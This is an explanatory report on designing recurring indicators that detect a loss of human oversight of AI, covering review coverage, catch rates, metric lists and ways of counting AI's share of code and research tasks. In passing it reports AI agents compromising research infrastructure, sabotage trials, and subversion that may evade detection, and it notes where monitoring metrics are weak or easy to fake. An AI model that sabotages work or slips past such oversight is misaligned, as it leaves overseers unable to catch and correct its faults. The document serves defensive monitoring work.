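# Designing recurring indicators that detect a loss of human oversight of AI early

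## What a loss of oversight is, and why to measure it early

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people understand and control an AI system well enough to find and correct what goes wrong. Oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up, as AI systems take on more of the work and the people responsible for it check less of it or stop keeping up with it. Oversight indicators are measurements that an organisation repeats, usually every month or quarter, to detect a loss of oversight early enough to reverse it. They matter to the companies that develop AI, which increasingly use AI in that development, and to the firms and governments that use AI.

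A software team might hand most of its programming to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. An engineer describes a feature in two sentences. An agent writes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague can review before it is added. The colleague sees that the tests pass, reads the agent's summary and approves the change. Every change is recorded as approved by a person. Eight months later, the system starts charging customers twice. Nobody on the team can explain how the billing code decides that a payment has gone through, so they ask an agent to investigate.

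This team is invented, but real developers have reported parts of its experience. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual remarks do not establish that Anthropic's staff have lost track of their codebase. The developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, resemble the invented team more closely. They accepted working code before they understood it, and some then handed the faults back to the AI. One explained that "people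 cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it".

### Oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight for the research and development of new AI systems, but the definition also applies to other work. An actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated code for errors. A team can understand a process without controlling it, or go through the activity of control without understanding. On the billing team, someone still approves every change, but the approval is no longer informed. An engineer who knows the code thoroughly but has no say over what ships has understanding without control.

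Chan and colleagues then separate four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much actually happens, which can be less than capacity because oversight takes money and time, or because people are negligent. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight. A made-up example, which counts only code changes per week, shows how these quantities change.

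| Changes per week | Before agents | Agents arrive, reviewers carry on as before | Agents improve and reviewers gain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Need careful reading (demand) | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Reviewers could read carefully (capacity) | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reviewers do read carefully (achieved) | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Gap | 10 | 110 | 0 |

In the middle column, the gap grows elevenfold even though no reviewer does less than before. An indicator that tracked only reviewers' effort would not detect this. Real oversight has no such convenient unit, and people disagree about how much of it is worth the delay and expense. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

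The third column is also a real possibility. Automation can free people from routine work so that they have time to check things. Agents also leave logs and other intermediate records that human colleagues do not, and an organisation can watch agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer over proposed changes, and found in a retrospective analysis that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This adds to oversight capacity, but it improves control more than understanding, because engineers may learn nothing from a fault that one AI system finds and another repairs.

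Other effects widen the gap. Agents produce more code and more experiments per hour, each of which may need checking. They may make errors that people find harder to spot than their own. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the familiarity that comes from doing the work by hand. Chan and colleagues offer higher-level programming languages as a hopeful precedent. Programmers who stopped writing assembly code, the instructions closest to the machine, went on to build more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. This is only partly reassuring, because a compiler translates by fixed rules, whereas an agent interprets an ambiguous request using its own assumptions, which a reviewer needs to know about.

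### Delegating, losing oversight, losing the way back

People who discuss AI at work often conflate delegating a task, losing oversight of it, and losing the ability to take it back. Delegation is the easiest of the three to observe and the least informative on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, treats deference to an AI system as a problem, or a sign of disempowerment, only when it leads people to a distorted picture of reality or to judgements and actions that are not really their own.

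People can delegate more work to AI agents while continuing to steer it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention means that somebody was following the work closely enough to redirect it, though it does not prove that the researchers understood everything the agents did.

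*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a small experiment that points the same way. In it, 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written by hand, and finished 20% faster. The marked drop in comprehension occurred among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Each program was a single method, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about large codebases, but the pattern suggests that the way people delegate matters as well as how much they delegate.

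To call something a loss of oversight, one has to say who lost oversight of what. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A head of engineering who never reads code may still decide what the product does. Software has also never depended on one person understanding all of it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) says the danger comes when shared understanding erodes and a team can no longer cover the gaps in its members' knowledge. An indicator that flags every engineer who cannot explain every file would therefore give false alarms in any healthy company.

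Formal authority is a poor guide to whether people still oversee an AI system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that governance frameworks commonly require a person to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI, but that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, describes the problem well beyond software, in the work of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final decision after the system has settled which options deserve attention.

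A loss of oversight is worse when it cannot be reversed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humanity is permanently disempowered only if it loses influence and permanently lacks any realistic means to restore it. The same test applies to a team. If the billing engineers have lost oversight, they can regain it by setting aside two weeks to read the code and repair it, unless the people who could have done so have left or fallen out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight needs.

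Changes at OpenAI hint at how a loss of oversight might start. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is probably right. It may also mean fewer people are learning from one another how the infrastructure works, and the attendance figures cannot distinguish the two.

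### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose influence in this way. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers, whose wages pay for what firms sell. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, both reasons weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.

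No step in the process has to look alarming. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than a rival that does not, so it relaxes that oversight. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, stresses that the first adopters succeed, which encourages their competitors to follow. Later, a board overrules its AI system's advice and the share price falls, or officials find that they do not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a sudden leap in AI capability nor an AI system that schemes against anyone. Economic output might grow throughout, so the usual statistics would look healthy.

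Societies have usually adapted to automation and ended up better off, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will happen again with AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. People with calculators still had to decide what to calculate. AI may also take over that kind of judgement, which would leave people with much less work to move on to. As a precedent, the researchers cite rentier states, which depend more on oil revenue than on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

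That reply depends on AI replacing people across nearly all cognitive work, and rentier states show only that accountability can weaken, not that it can be lost permanently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for underdeveloping the social mechanisms that they add to more technical accounts. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and notes that advanced AI might itself help people avoid them. Someone who builds indicators doesn't need to settle that dispute, only to accept the smaller claim that oversight can be lost through a series of individually reasonable steps, with no event that would prompt anyone to investigate. The billing team lost oversight this way without any civilisational drift.

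### Measuring before the harm

If the loss comes by degrees, a single test is a poor way to detect it, because it measures the level on one date and nobody knows which level is safe. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Repeated measurements can at least be compared with earlier ones. A single result can also become outdated within months. Before June 2026, agents' total running time in OpenAI's research organisation was below total human labour, and by mid-August it was three times as large. An annual review in May would have missed this change.

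*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small declines in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and suggests methods like those of longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence on automated AI research insufficient and calls for better access to indicators. But it expects experts to keep disagreeing even with more data, because they start from different assumptions about how such research works.

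When choosing what to measure, it matters whether an indicator changes before the outcome of concern (a leading indicator) or after it (a lagging indicator). *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles, on teams that no longer understand their own software. The late signs in these accounts are slower recovery from failures and a rising share of changes that cause them. One practitioner contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Among the earlier signs are shallower reviews, and developers who paste an error message into a chatbot before forming any idea of the cause. This ordering is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' experience, and the review did not test whether shallow reviews in one quarter predict slow recoveries in the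 next. An organisation that uses review depth as a leading indicator should therefore treat it as a hypothesis and check it against its own incidents.

Most of the candidate indicators are also proxies for something nobody can measure directly. Understanding is especially hard to measure, and a practitioner in the same review conceded that "none of these metrics measure human understanding directly". Proxies can often be interpreted in two ways. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude's code works. But interventions would also decline if a team had stopped paying attention. Only a second measurement, such as the number of faults that surface later, can distinguish between these explanations, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading their 14 proposed metrics in combination.

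An early indicator therefore has to change early enough to leave time for a response, be practical for the organisation to collect repeatedly, be hard to fake, and be something someone can act on. The share of changes with a human approval is easy to collect every week, but it gives no early warning and is easy to fake. The billing team would have scored 100% until the day of the double charges, and approving a change takes only a click. Recovery time is much harder to fake but reveals a loss late. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes a quarterly audit that picks out frequently changed files, checks which of them came from AI, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. This comes close to measuring understanding directly and might show a loss months before an incident does, but it takes up skilled people's time, so a busy team will be tempted to skip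 it.

The demand for action is the easiest to forget. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list lagging indicators as one way sensing fails. An indicator supplies only the sensing. Someone also needs to receive the number in time to act on it, and to have the authority to slow the merging of code, add reviewers or take a task back from the agents. OpenAI showed in July 2026 that a large developer can intervene. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

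## Choosing which quantities to track

The billing team's double charges began with a fault that got into the code and past review. An organisation can count such faults once customers complain, but by then the damage has happened. It can act sooner if it measures the quantities that determine how many faults get through. In a simple model:

faults that escape = volume × fault rate × (1 − review coverage × catch rate)

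Volume is the number of changes, decisions or experiments in a period, and the fault rate is the share of them that contain a fault. Review coverage is the share of them that a person looked at before they took effect. The catch rate is the share of faults in reviewed work that reviewers find. Coverage times catch rate is therefore the share of all faults that review removes.

More faults can escape review even when the AI improves and reviewers look at the same share of changes. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 2% contain a fault. Reviewers look at 80% of the changes and find 60% of the faults in them, so review removes 48% of all faults and about 1.0 a month escapes. Two years later, better agents have halved the fault rate to 1%, but the team merges 283 changes a month, which contain 2.83 faults. Reviewers still look at 80% of the changes, but more hastily, and find only 30%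 of the faults in them. Review now removes 24% of all faults, and about 2.2 a month escape, about twice as many as before.

The volume and coverage figures are partly based on real data. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects and found a median increase of 183% in the code that regular contributors submitted between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. The example illustrates how the terms combine and does not describe a real team, because the fault and catch rates are made up and the researchers measured volume by the amount of code rather than the number of changes.

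A manager who tracked only the fault rate would have seen an improvement, and one who tracked only coverage would have seen no change. With a catch rate of 30%, reviewing everything would reduce escapes only from 2.2 to 2.0, whereas restoring the catch rate to 60% would reduce them to 1.5. To get back to 1.0, reviewers would have to catch about 79% of the faults in the work they review, a higher share than they caught when they had a third as much to read. An automated reviewer that found a third of the remaining faults, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's analysis of its past incidents, would leave about 1.4.

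Coverage can be high while the catch rate is low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that would have exposed the fault. The fault rate is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. In the same paper, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Mitchell and colleagues add that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and for situations that demand deep familiarity, which are the cases where oversight matters most. The average catch rate can therefore be high even when reviewers miss the most harmful faults.

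The model assumes that unreviewed changes are as likely to be faulty as reviewed ones, but sensible reviewers pick the risky changes. It also treats its terms as independent, although more volume probably lowers the catch rate if the same people have to read more in the same hours. It counts a misspelt label and a double charge as one fault each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests measuring how far organisations deploy autonomous agents in critical or safety-relevant workflows, which would help account for such differences in severity. The model also omits whether anyone understands the system well enough to repair the faults that escape. The list of things to measure should therefore include the stakes of the work and people's understanding of the system, alongside the four terms.

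### The 14 metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues designed their metrics for AI research and development (R&D) and sorted them into four groups by data source: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of ongoing work, and facts about the organisation's structure and spending. They also judged how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. A dash marks metrics they do not link to any part of the oversight gap.

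| Group | Metric | Part of the oversight gap | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on tests of AI R&D tasks | – | High | Low |
| | People, AI systems and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Demand | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch in trials | Capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | Demand | High | Low to moderate |
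| | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | – | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Capacity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI output, by level of oversight (retrospectives) | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
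| | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | Demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Capacity, achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Division of computing power among uses | – | Moderate to high | High |
| | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | – | High | Moderate |
| | Actions AI systems may take, and the approval each needs (permission lists) | Demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

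The retrospectives come closest to the escaped-fault formula. For a sample of AI outputs, a company records whether a person reviewed each one, which defects were found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review or afterwards. This gives estimates of coverage, fault rate and catch rate, although all of them omit defects that nobody has found yet. In the sabotage trials, experimenters instruct an AI system to undermine research in a sealed-off copy of the company's environment, and measure the catch rate as how often the oversight systems detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mostly tests automated monitoring rather than the people involved. Permission lists show where the rules allow coverage to be zero. None of the 14 is a plain count of AI output or a direct test of whether people understand the work, so an organisation that adopted all of them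 would still have to add both.

Chan and colleagues recommend different starting points for different actors. For companies, they consider AI's part in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists the most feasible metrics. Subversion incidents take somewhat more effort to track. Retrospectives take the most, so companies are likely to build this metric last even though it is the most informative. Even the survey of high-stakes decisions is rated only low to moderate in feasibility. A company first has to settle which decisions count and how to judge AI's part in them. It can then add the survey questions to existing sign-offs, such as the approval of a large training run.

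Companies can measure the extent of automation fairly easily from headcount, how they divide computing power, and the share of spending that goes on computing. To compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, they can start with test scores and staff surveys. Governments should develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. High-stakes decisions, subversion incidents and the two computing measures are promising candidates for this reporting. Third parties, such as non-profit research organisations, can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and can build the time-tracking software and surveys that companies would need.

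Many of these indicators also suit organisations that use AI but don't develop it. A bank that uses AI to assess credit applications has no reason to track the computing power needed to reach a given test score. But it could adopt permission lists, time records and retrospectives almost unchanged, replacing pull requests with credit applications.

### CSET's indicators, and why data may not settle the argument

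CSET's list came from a July 2025 workshop on automating AI R&D. CSET marked the indicators that seemed especially easy to collect at the time and those that would be especially valuable.

| Group | Easy and valuable | Valuable | Easy | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities (may lead) | Tasks that take people a long time | "Messy" tasks with vague goals; learning new facts and skills on the fly | – | – |
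| Tests of AI R&D ability (may lead) | – | – | Software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments | Coming up with ideas; strategy and leadership |
| Signs inside AI companies (may trail) | Pace of AI R&D progress; researchers' impressions | Size and sophistication of the tasks that people delegate to AI | Gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases | Spending; employment patterns; which tasks AI R&D involves |

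The two lists overlap on test scores, spending, staffing, the pace of progress and staff opinion. CSET adds the gap between internal and released models, which matters because outsiders cannot examine a model they have never seen. Someone who tracked only CSET's list would learn a lot about whether AI research was speeding up but little about whether reviewers were keeping up with it. The item closest to measuring oversight is the size of delegated tasks, for which CSET suggests counting how often people review the work or intervene.

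Either list works better with an agreed breakdown of the work, because a company-wide average can hide a part that nobody checks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* provides a first version for AI companies, dividing their research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it.

CSET expects some disagreements to persist even with better data. These come from four models of how automation works. In the first, AI takes over a growing fraction of research and the gains compound. A 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, while human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. In the second, automation grows in the same way, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off early. The third is based on Amdahl's law, a computer science principle about bottlenecks. In this model, the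 activities that AI cannot do would limit the overall pace and keep people closely involved. In the fourth, the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central.

An increase in the share of work done by AI is compatible with all four models, at least early on. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could call it a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. Likewise, if AI automates more tasks each quarter, progress could be accelerating, or AI could be using up the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. CSET does list one indicator that helps distinguish between the models: whether researchers keep having to take on new, hard-to-automate tasks. If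 they do, that is some evidence that they will continue to be needed.

Even evaluators with inside access are left with a wide range of estimates. According to the website Globaia, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

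Someone who monitors oversight can avoid much of this argument by tracking quantities that mean the same thing whichever model is right. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30% is bad news under all four models, while a doubling in the pace of research is more alarming under some than others. An organisation with time for only a few indicators should therefore prefer the terms of the escaped-fault formula to measures of how much work AI has automated.

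### Which candidates give early warning

Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened, so there may be much less time to intervene once the figures look worrying. But whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome of concern. The hours people spend on review may fall after a company adopts agents, but well before anyone discovers the faults that hasty review missed. For oversight, it makes sense to judge an indicator's timing against the discovery of those faults. On that basis, the main candidates compare roughly as follows.

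| Candidate | Timing | Practical to repeat | Hard to fake | Something to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI test scores | Leads | Yes, until models reach the top score | Partly | Rarely |
| Volume of AI output | Leads | Yes | No | Yes: slow down merging |
| Permission lists | Leads | Yes | No: practice can differ from policy | Yes: change the permission |
| Hours spent on review | Leads | Needs tracking software | Partly | Yes: free up reviewers |
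| Review coverage | Leads, weakly | Yes | No: a click is enough | Yes: require review |
| Catch rate on planted faults | Leads | Takes skilled people's time | Mostly | Yes: add or train reviewers |
| Computing share of spending | Lags | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Defect retrospectives | Lag | Need a tracking system | Mostly | Yes: review that kind of work more closely |
| Subversion incidents | Lag | Need monitoring | Partly: AI systems may evade detection | Yes: restrict the system |

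No candidate quantity does well on every criterion, and those that take the least effort to collect are generally the easiest to fake. OpenAI describes a similar trade-off in its own figures. The amount of code its teams produce is easy to gather but hard to interpret, while agent success rates could be more useful but are complex to develop and validate.

Incident counts lag behind a loss of oversight because a fault is counted only after it has passed review and been discovered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests for approval and may eventually disengage. This can happen long before a fault gets through, so having few recorded incidents is poor evidence that review works.

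Test scores can give the earliest warning, because AI systems acquire an ability before companies put it to use. But a test stops being useful for tracking progress once models saturate it. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement. Staff surveys are an alternative, but they are easy to get wrong. METR (2026) found in one version of its review of an Anthropic risk report that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still recommended a larger sample and more granular response options. It also asked the company to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

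Bodkin and colleagues take the complaint about timing further, describing Chan and colleagues' metrics as lagging proxies for how much AI has automated research. This description fits the retrospectives but is too broad, since their examples include test scores, which Chan and colleagues and CSET both class as leading indicators. They are more convincing when they point out that nobody knows what value of these metrics would indicate excessive risk, and that the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not measure whether staff understand the work.

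Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of evidence that are meant to lead, most of it from logs of staff working with agents:

- how concrete people's specifications are
- how far people probe and redirect the agent
- how often and how long they inspect its output
- how complete and accurate the documentation is, and how much people revise it
- how often, how quickly and with how many comments they review code.

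Most of these metrics need internal data, and nobody has piloted them. The researchers accept that stable values would not prove good comprehension, and that the metrics also lack a clear threshold. They suggest checking the metrics against comprehension audits, in which people explain their work to an independent auditor.

Chan and colleagues advise reading the metrics in combination, which helps more with ambiguity than with delay. More use of AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless on its own, but together with more defects in AI output it could be a serious concern. A rise in the computing share of spending might come from agents or from larger training runs, and the division of computing power among uses helps to show which. Two lagging metrics still lag when read together, but an organisation can act on an early, ambiguous measurement and use the later ones to check whether that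 was right.

The escaped-fault formula is one way to combine them. A team can know its volume and coverage on the last day of the month. If it adds the fault rate from its latest retrospective and the catch rate from its latest test with planted faults, it can estimate how many faults are escaping now, possibly months before customers report them. The estimate's accuracy depends on how recent each term is. For example, a team that merged 283 changes and used its old catch rate of 60% would estimate 1.5 escaped faults when the true figure was 2.2.

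## Measuring how much of the work AI does

The volume term in the escaped-fault formula counts all of a team's output, whether from people or agents. The AI share of work is the fraction of an output, such as merged code or completed research tasks, that AI produced. Several large companies have announced this share for their code, but each counts something slightly different.

### The AI share of code

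Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 75% figure covers new code that AI generated and engineers approved, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. That description doesn't specify whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes. Nor does an engineer's approval show how closely they reviewed the code.

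Anthropic uses a more exact definition, the share of lines of code merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Production code is the code its live products and systems run on. The share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview.

Press reports give different figures for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80%, while the technology news site The Decoder reported over 90% from the same document. A footnote in that document explains the difference. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code, while the 80% is a measurement of production code alone. The two figures can both be true. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines into production,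 of which AI wrote 82,000, and its staff also use AI to write 80,000 lines of scripts. AI then wrote 82% of the production code and 90% of all code.

A figure of about 80% also circulates for OpenAI's AI share of code, but the company's own account of its research, published in September 2026, gives no such figure. The 80% has no stated unit or scope, so it cannot be compared with Google's figure or Anthropic's, even though it looks the same as one of them.

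The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a team merges ten pull requests in a week. Agents wrote two of them, at 4,000 lines each, and people wrote the other eight, at 250 lines each. The agents' work took 10 commits (saved sets of changes) and the people's took 30. An autocomplete tool offered the developers 200 suggestions. They accepted 60, which supplied 500 lines in total across six of their pull requests.

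| What the team counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that AI wrote | 8,500 of 10,000 | 85% |
| Pull requests containing any AI code | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| AI suggestions that developers accepted | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Commits that agents made | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Pull requests that agents wrote | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The acceptance rate measures how often the autocomplete tool is useful, not how much of the work AI does. It would stay at 30% if the team wrote ten times as much code by hand. The other four are all legitimate measures of AI's share of the work. Lines are the best guide to how much there is to read, and pull requests are the best guide to how many decisions reviewers have to make.

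Some companies use people as the denominator. Meta's internal target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor describes Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's, but Meta could meet its target with AI writing only about 49% of its code if all engineers wrote equal amounts and the other 35% used no AI.

Any of these counts also depends on identifying which code came from AI. A company can log what its coding tools write and match the logs to the merged lines, have agents put a marker on each commit, or ask developers to label their changes. The logs and markers miss code that someone copies from a chatbot in a browser, and a line that an agent drafted and a person rewrote has no obvious author. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution, and points out that the lines it does not attribute to Claude include automatically generated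 code, so people write less by hand than the remainder suggests. Outsiders can count only public commits that carry some visible sign of the tool. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, at 4.5%, but a count of that sort misses unmarked commits and all private code.

Lines of code also overstate what AI contributes. In an analysis of how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, METR (2026) suggests that AI code might be more than twice as verbose as human code for the same job. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to their research because they enjoy making it. These are reasons to discount line counts when measuring productivity, but they matter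 less for oversight, since a reviewer has to read a verbose function whether or not it was worth writing.

### Why a share near 100% stops being useful

The AI share of code cannot exceed 100%, but the amount of AI code can keep growing. If *s* is the AI share of lines, there are *s* / (1 − *s*) AI lines for each line a person writes. This ratio rose from 1 to 3 when Google's share went from 50% to 75%, and it is 9 at a share of 90% and 99 at 99%. If the people on a team write a steady 1,000 lines a month, a rise in the AI share from 90% to 99% increases the AI code merged each month elevenfold, from 9,000 lines to 99,000.

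Attribution errors also matter more when the AI share is high. If a company fails to recognise five AI lines in every hundred it merges, a true share of 99% appears as 94%, and the ratio of AI to human lines appears as 16 instead of 99. At that level, a change of one or two percentage points between quarters could easily come from the logging software.

The share can also give a false impression of how much code people write. If Anthropic's company-wide share applies to its typical engineer, whose daily merged code has grown eightfold since 2024, then someone who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800, of which Claude wrote more than 640. That leaves up to 160 lines from other sources, compared with 100 lines in total in 2024, although some of the 160 may be automatically generated or written by Claude without attribution. People may therefore write as much as before while the share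 climbs from almost nothing to 80%. The amount of code that engineers are supposed to understand but did not write has certainly grown. An organisation that tracks the AI share should also record the number of AI and human lines, and rely on those counts once the share passes about 90%.

### Rating tasks on Epoch AI's scale

Counts of code miss work that produces no code, such as deciding which experiment to run or interpreting its results. Epoch AI sorts its sixty-odd tasks in AI research into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It modelled the list on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy. O*NET's own task descriptions are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. Epoch AI's ratings have the following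 meanings.

| Rating | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | None | All of the work |
| 1: marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, done as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
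| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5: autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The list of human tasks will also become outdated. AI systems that communicate with one another in other ways may not need anyone to write a memo of key findings, and if they come to do research differently from humans, the list would not cover that work.

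Anthropic used this scale for the first of the three measurements in its September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. As of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

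The 26% figure is more informative than the 80% figure for code, partly because it has room to rise and partly because people's role changes between 3 and 4. They go from making the decisions as the work proceeds to seeing a largely finished result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says the worry behind the measurement is a shift to AI making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

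The figure also depends on how the tasks are weighted, which another organisation would have to decide for itself. Suppose a team has ten equally common tasks and agents lead six of them. Those six now take up only a tenth of the staff's time because the agents do most of the work. AI's share is 60% if each task counts equally but only 10% if tasks are weighted by current staff hours, so weighting by hours would make AI's role look small precisely where people have withdrawn. It is safer to fix the weights at the start, as statisticians do with the basket of goods in a price index, and to publish a revised series when the list of tasks changes.

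The other choice is who rates the tasks. Claude did much of the work at Anthropic and also judged how much of it Claude had done, using written records that may omit what people decided in conversation. Human raters would take a long time to rate 15,000 tasks, but they could rate a few hundred at random each quarter and compare their ratings with the AI judge's. When a newer model replaces the judge, it should re-rate some of the old tasks. Otherwise, a rise from 26% to 35% might only mean that the new judge gives higher ratings for the same work.

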